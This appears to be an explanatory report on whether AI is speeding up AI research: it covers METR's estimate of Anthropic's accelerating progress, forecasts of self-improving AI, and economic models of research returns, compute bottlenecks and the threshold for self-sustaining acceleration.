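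METR's estimate depends heavily on how it analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

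The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress on Epoch AI's own index. Models may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on other tasks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which implies a large change in software progress. If compute and software contributed equally to the earlier improvement, and the contribution from compute then stayed the same while the total doubled, the contribution from software must have tripled. A laboratory that used to gain threefold a year from software would now gain 27-fold (3³). Much of that could come from better data or more practice problems rather than a much better optimiser or architecture.

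METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. This is compatible with staff feeling twelve times as productive because, by Amdahl's law, using AI to make 55% of the research process twelve times as fast would only double the speed of the whole process.

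In the same assessment, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic improvements, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back within twelve months, which is relevant to how close current methods are to their limits. METR was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outside readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how its progress looked. METR took no payment and criticised the company where it disagreed,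 finding that the public August report understated the acceleration. METR also judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree widely about how soon AI will improve itself without help. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told *Der Spiegel* that the chance of self-improving AI was about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, 2026). Clune has a stake in the answer too, because he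 co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised more than $650 million to build such a system.

"Self-improving" is vaguer than "fully trains its successor", and neither man said how much better the next model would have to be. Both forecasts could be true even if learning algorithms are near optimal, since an AI might train its successor without human help but make it only slightly more efficient.

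The same article quotes Zitong Yang, who had recently completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. In June, Yang said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at checking its own results. An AI that cannot tell whether its new method is good may get stuck after one round. Five months and several models later, METR understood that AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

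## Whether improvements compound

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. AI may have moved progress to a higher but steady speed, or each better model may speed up the search for the next one enough to keep progress accelerating. Economists analyse the difference using Charles Jones's 1995 model of invention.

### Research effort against harder ideas

In Jones's model, the rate of improvement depends on how much research effort goes in and how hard new ideas have become to find. For software with efficiency *A* and research effort *R*:

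growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *c* is a constant, and β controls how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and lower if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

The returns to software research, *r*, is the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, or 2.7 times at *r* = 0.7 and 1.8 times at *r* = 1.2.

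Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, with no penalty for parallel work. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. At *r* = 0.7, they need 2.7 times as much research for the next doubling, so it takes 1.35 times as long, and the growth rate falls by 26%. At *r* = 1.2, they need only 1.8 times as much, and the growth rate rises by 12%. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the first five take this many days:

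| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| Third | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| Fourth | 73 | 30 | 21 |
| Fifth | 98 | 30 | 19 |
| Total, before rounding | 296 | 150 | 121 |

Efficiency rises 32-fold in every column, and this takes less than ten months even at *r* = 0.7, where progress slows throughout. Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore warn in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could be very fast for a while even without a self-sustaining acceleration. They guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. At *r* = 1.2, doubling times would keep getting shorter and efficiency would become infinite after 275 days, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

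A penalty for parallel work makes both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%. The growth rate then falls by about 8% per doubling at *r* = 0.7 and rises by 4% at *r* = 1.2. The penalty may be larger for copies of one model, which tend to produce the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues take METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun as a sign that running more agents currently adds little.

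### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for a laboratory run by AI, so researchers estimate it from research done by people. During steady growth, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1.

Ege Erdil and colleagues did this for several fields in 2024, using the number of researchers as the measure of effort. Eth and Davidson report their central estimates:

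| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition (training compute) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and even this range doesn't account for the possibility that the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort. Researchers' ability may have changed over the years, and their computing power certainly increased.

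Eth and Davidson raised the range to 1–4 because better software also makes AI more capable, which a measure of efficiency alone misses. They then lowered it to 0.5–2 because progress might be slower if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time, starting with image recognition:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
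| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop methods for ever larger runs | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The final figure depends on several rough judgements. The first adjustment, which doubles *r*, is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which gives about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1 at the start.

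They also assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows. They estimate that full automation would first multiply the pace of software progress by 2 to 32, with a median of 8. In their simulations, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone then produce at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that they produce at least ten years' worth.

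Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI would progress ten times as fast within about 18 months.

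Any error in the measured rate of past progress also affects *r*. Suppose research effort triples every year. Then *r* is 2.1 if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, but 0.1 if it improves by 12%, the figure that follows from Whitfill's statistical correction.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

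That ceiling could still be high. In one example from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. But however high the ceiling, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

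Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

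The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was σ = 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The next estimate was based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The cost of such experiments rose faster than researchers' pay because the models grew so quickly. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

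The data are not good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates do not depend on the exact fraction, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%.

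There are several possible ways around a shortage of compute:

- Better software makes experiments cheaper. If a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.
- Researchers can extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- AI researchers could waste fewer experiments, by finding bugs before a run starts and stopping it once the result is clear.
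- They could work more on scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

The first of these does not help if experiments have to be close to the size of the latest model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms then improve the experiments and the final training run equally, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of experiments. Extrapolation does help, but if researchers can always extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size, they get a one-time thousandfold increase in useful experiments. For progress to keep accelerating, they would have to learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions, which may be difficult. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

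Laboratories could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams more staff, more compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Training runs can also take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, it could shorten a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. They think retraining is more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it.

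### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Compute may also limit progress in another way, because the largest past gains in efficiency grew with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is fixed at 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, AI researchers could make many discoveries without producing a better model.

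Historical estimates of *r* would then be too high, because they attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers. Ho, who makes this argument for Epoch AI, now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he did before, although a faster measured rate of software progress is evidence for one. He still thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI researchers could improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year.

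But developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. The gains from better data may also depend less on the size of the run. Ho replies that if algorithms that work well in small runs were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker if a much larger AI workforce does the searching.

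### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They describe each of these three links with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without outside help if the three links together are strong enough:

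return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

In symbols:

(*g*_A ÷ *g*_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The second, ε_RC, is how strongly research effort *R* responds to capability *C*, and the third, ε_CA, is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency *A*. Davidson and Houlden combine all three terms in one number, *r*, because they count a gain in capability as extra AI researchers.

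Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, which makes the first term 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the third term at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The second term must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research about 15% more productive. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same amount of time.

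Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have had to become 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

No study has measured the effect of a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues use an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In the March 2026 survey, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

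Both numbers depend heavily on assumptions. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If it improved only 1.5-fold, the threshold would be 42%. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold because each unit of effort would be yielding less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

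The 9% relies on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate. If productivity actually doubled, the figure would be 4%. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the gain in research effort, since research also needs compute. However, the 9% is an average, and the recent rate may be higher. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level over the last five of the 16 points, the rate over those five would be about 15% a point, right at the threshold.

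Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite the same analysis, so this is not independent evidence. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who made the calculation, describe it as "very loose" and a first draft. They write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

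The calculation also leaves out money. A laboratory with better models earns more or attracts more investment, and can spend the money on chips and data. Including this effect makes acceleration more likely, although the effect is slower than that of improving software because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Why progress may come in spurts

Even if the condition holds today, it may stop holding later, because the three links need not keep the same strength. This happens, for example, when AI can improve only one of two necessary processes. If their compute costs add up and their efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the overall efficiency *A* is given by:

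1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both efficiencies start at 2 and only *A*₂ improves, the effect on the whole is:

| Improvement in *A*₂ | Overall efficiency | Overall effect of another 1% gain in *A*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01% |

At first, half of each improvement carries over to the whole, but after a tenfold improvement, less than a tenth of each further improvement does. Better algorithms then barely make the model more capable, so they barely help it find the next improvement, and the rapid growth ends.

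A spurt can also end because the process being improved reaches its limit, as when a kernel nears the chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a spurt might begin with faster kernels and better settings, then stall until AI could also find and test new architectures. For the first year or so, it could look like the start of a lasting acceleration.

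Progress could also speed up in some abilities and not in others. To find better algorithms, an AI needs to be good at optimising code against a clear score. Those algorithms might make it much better at programming and mathematics but do little for work where success is hard to measure or good training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could still broaden if, for example, the AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.
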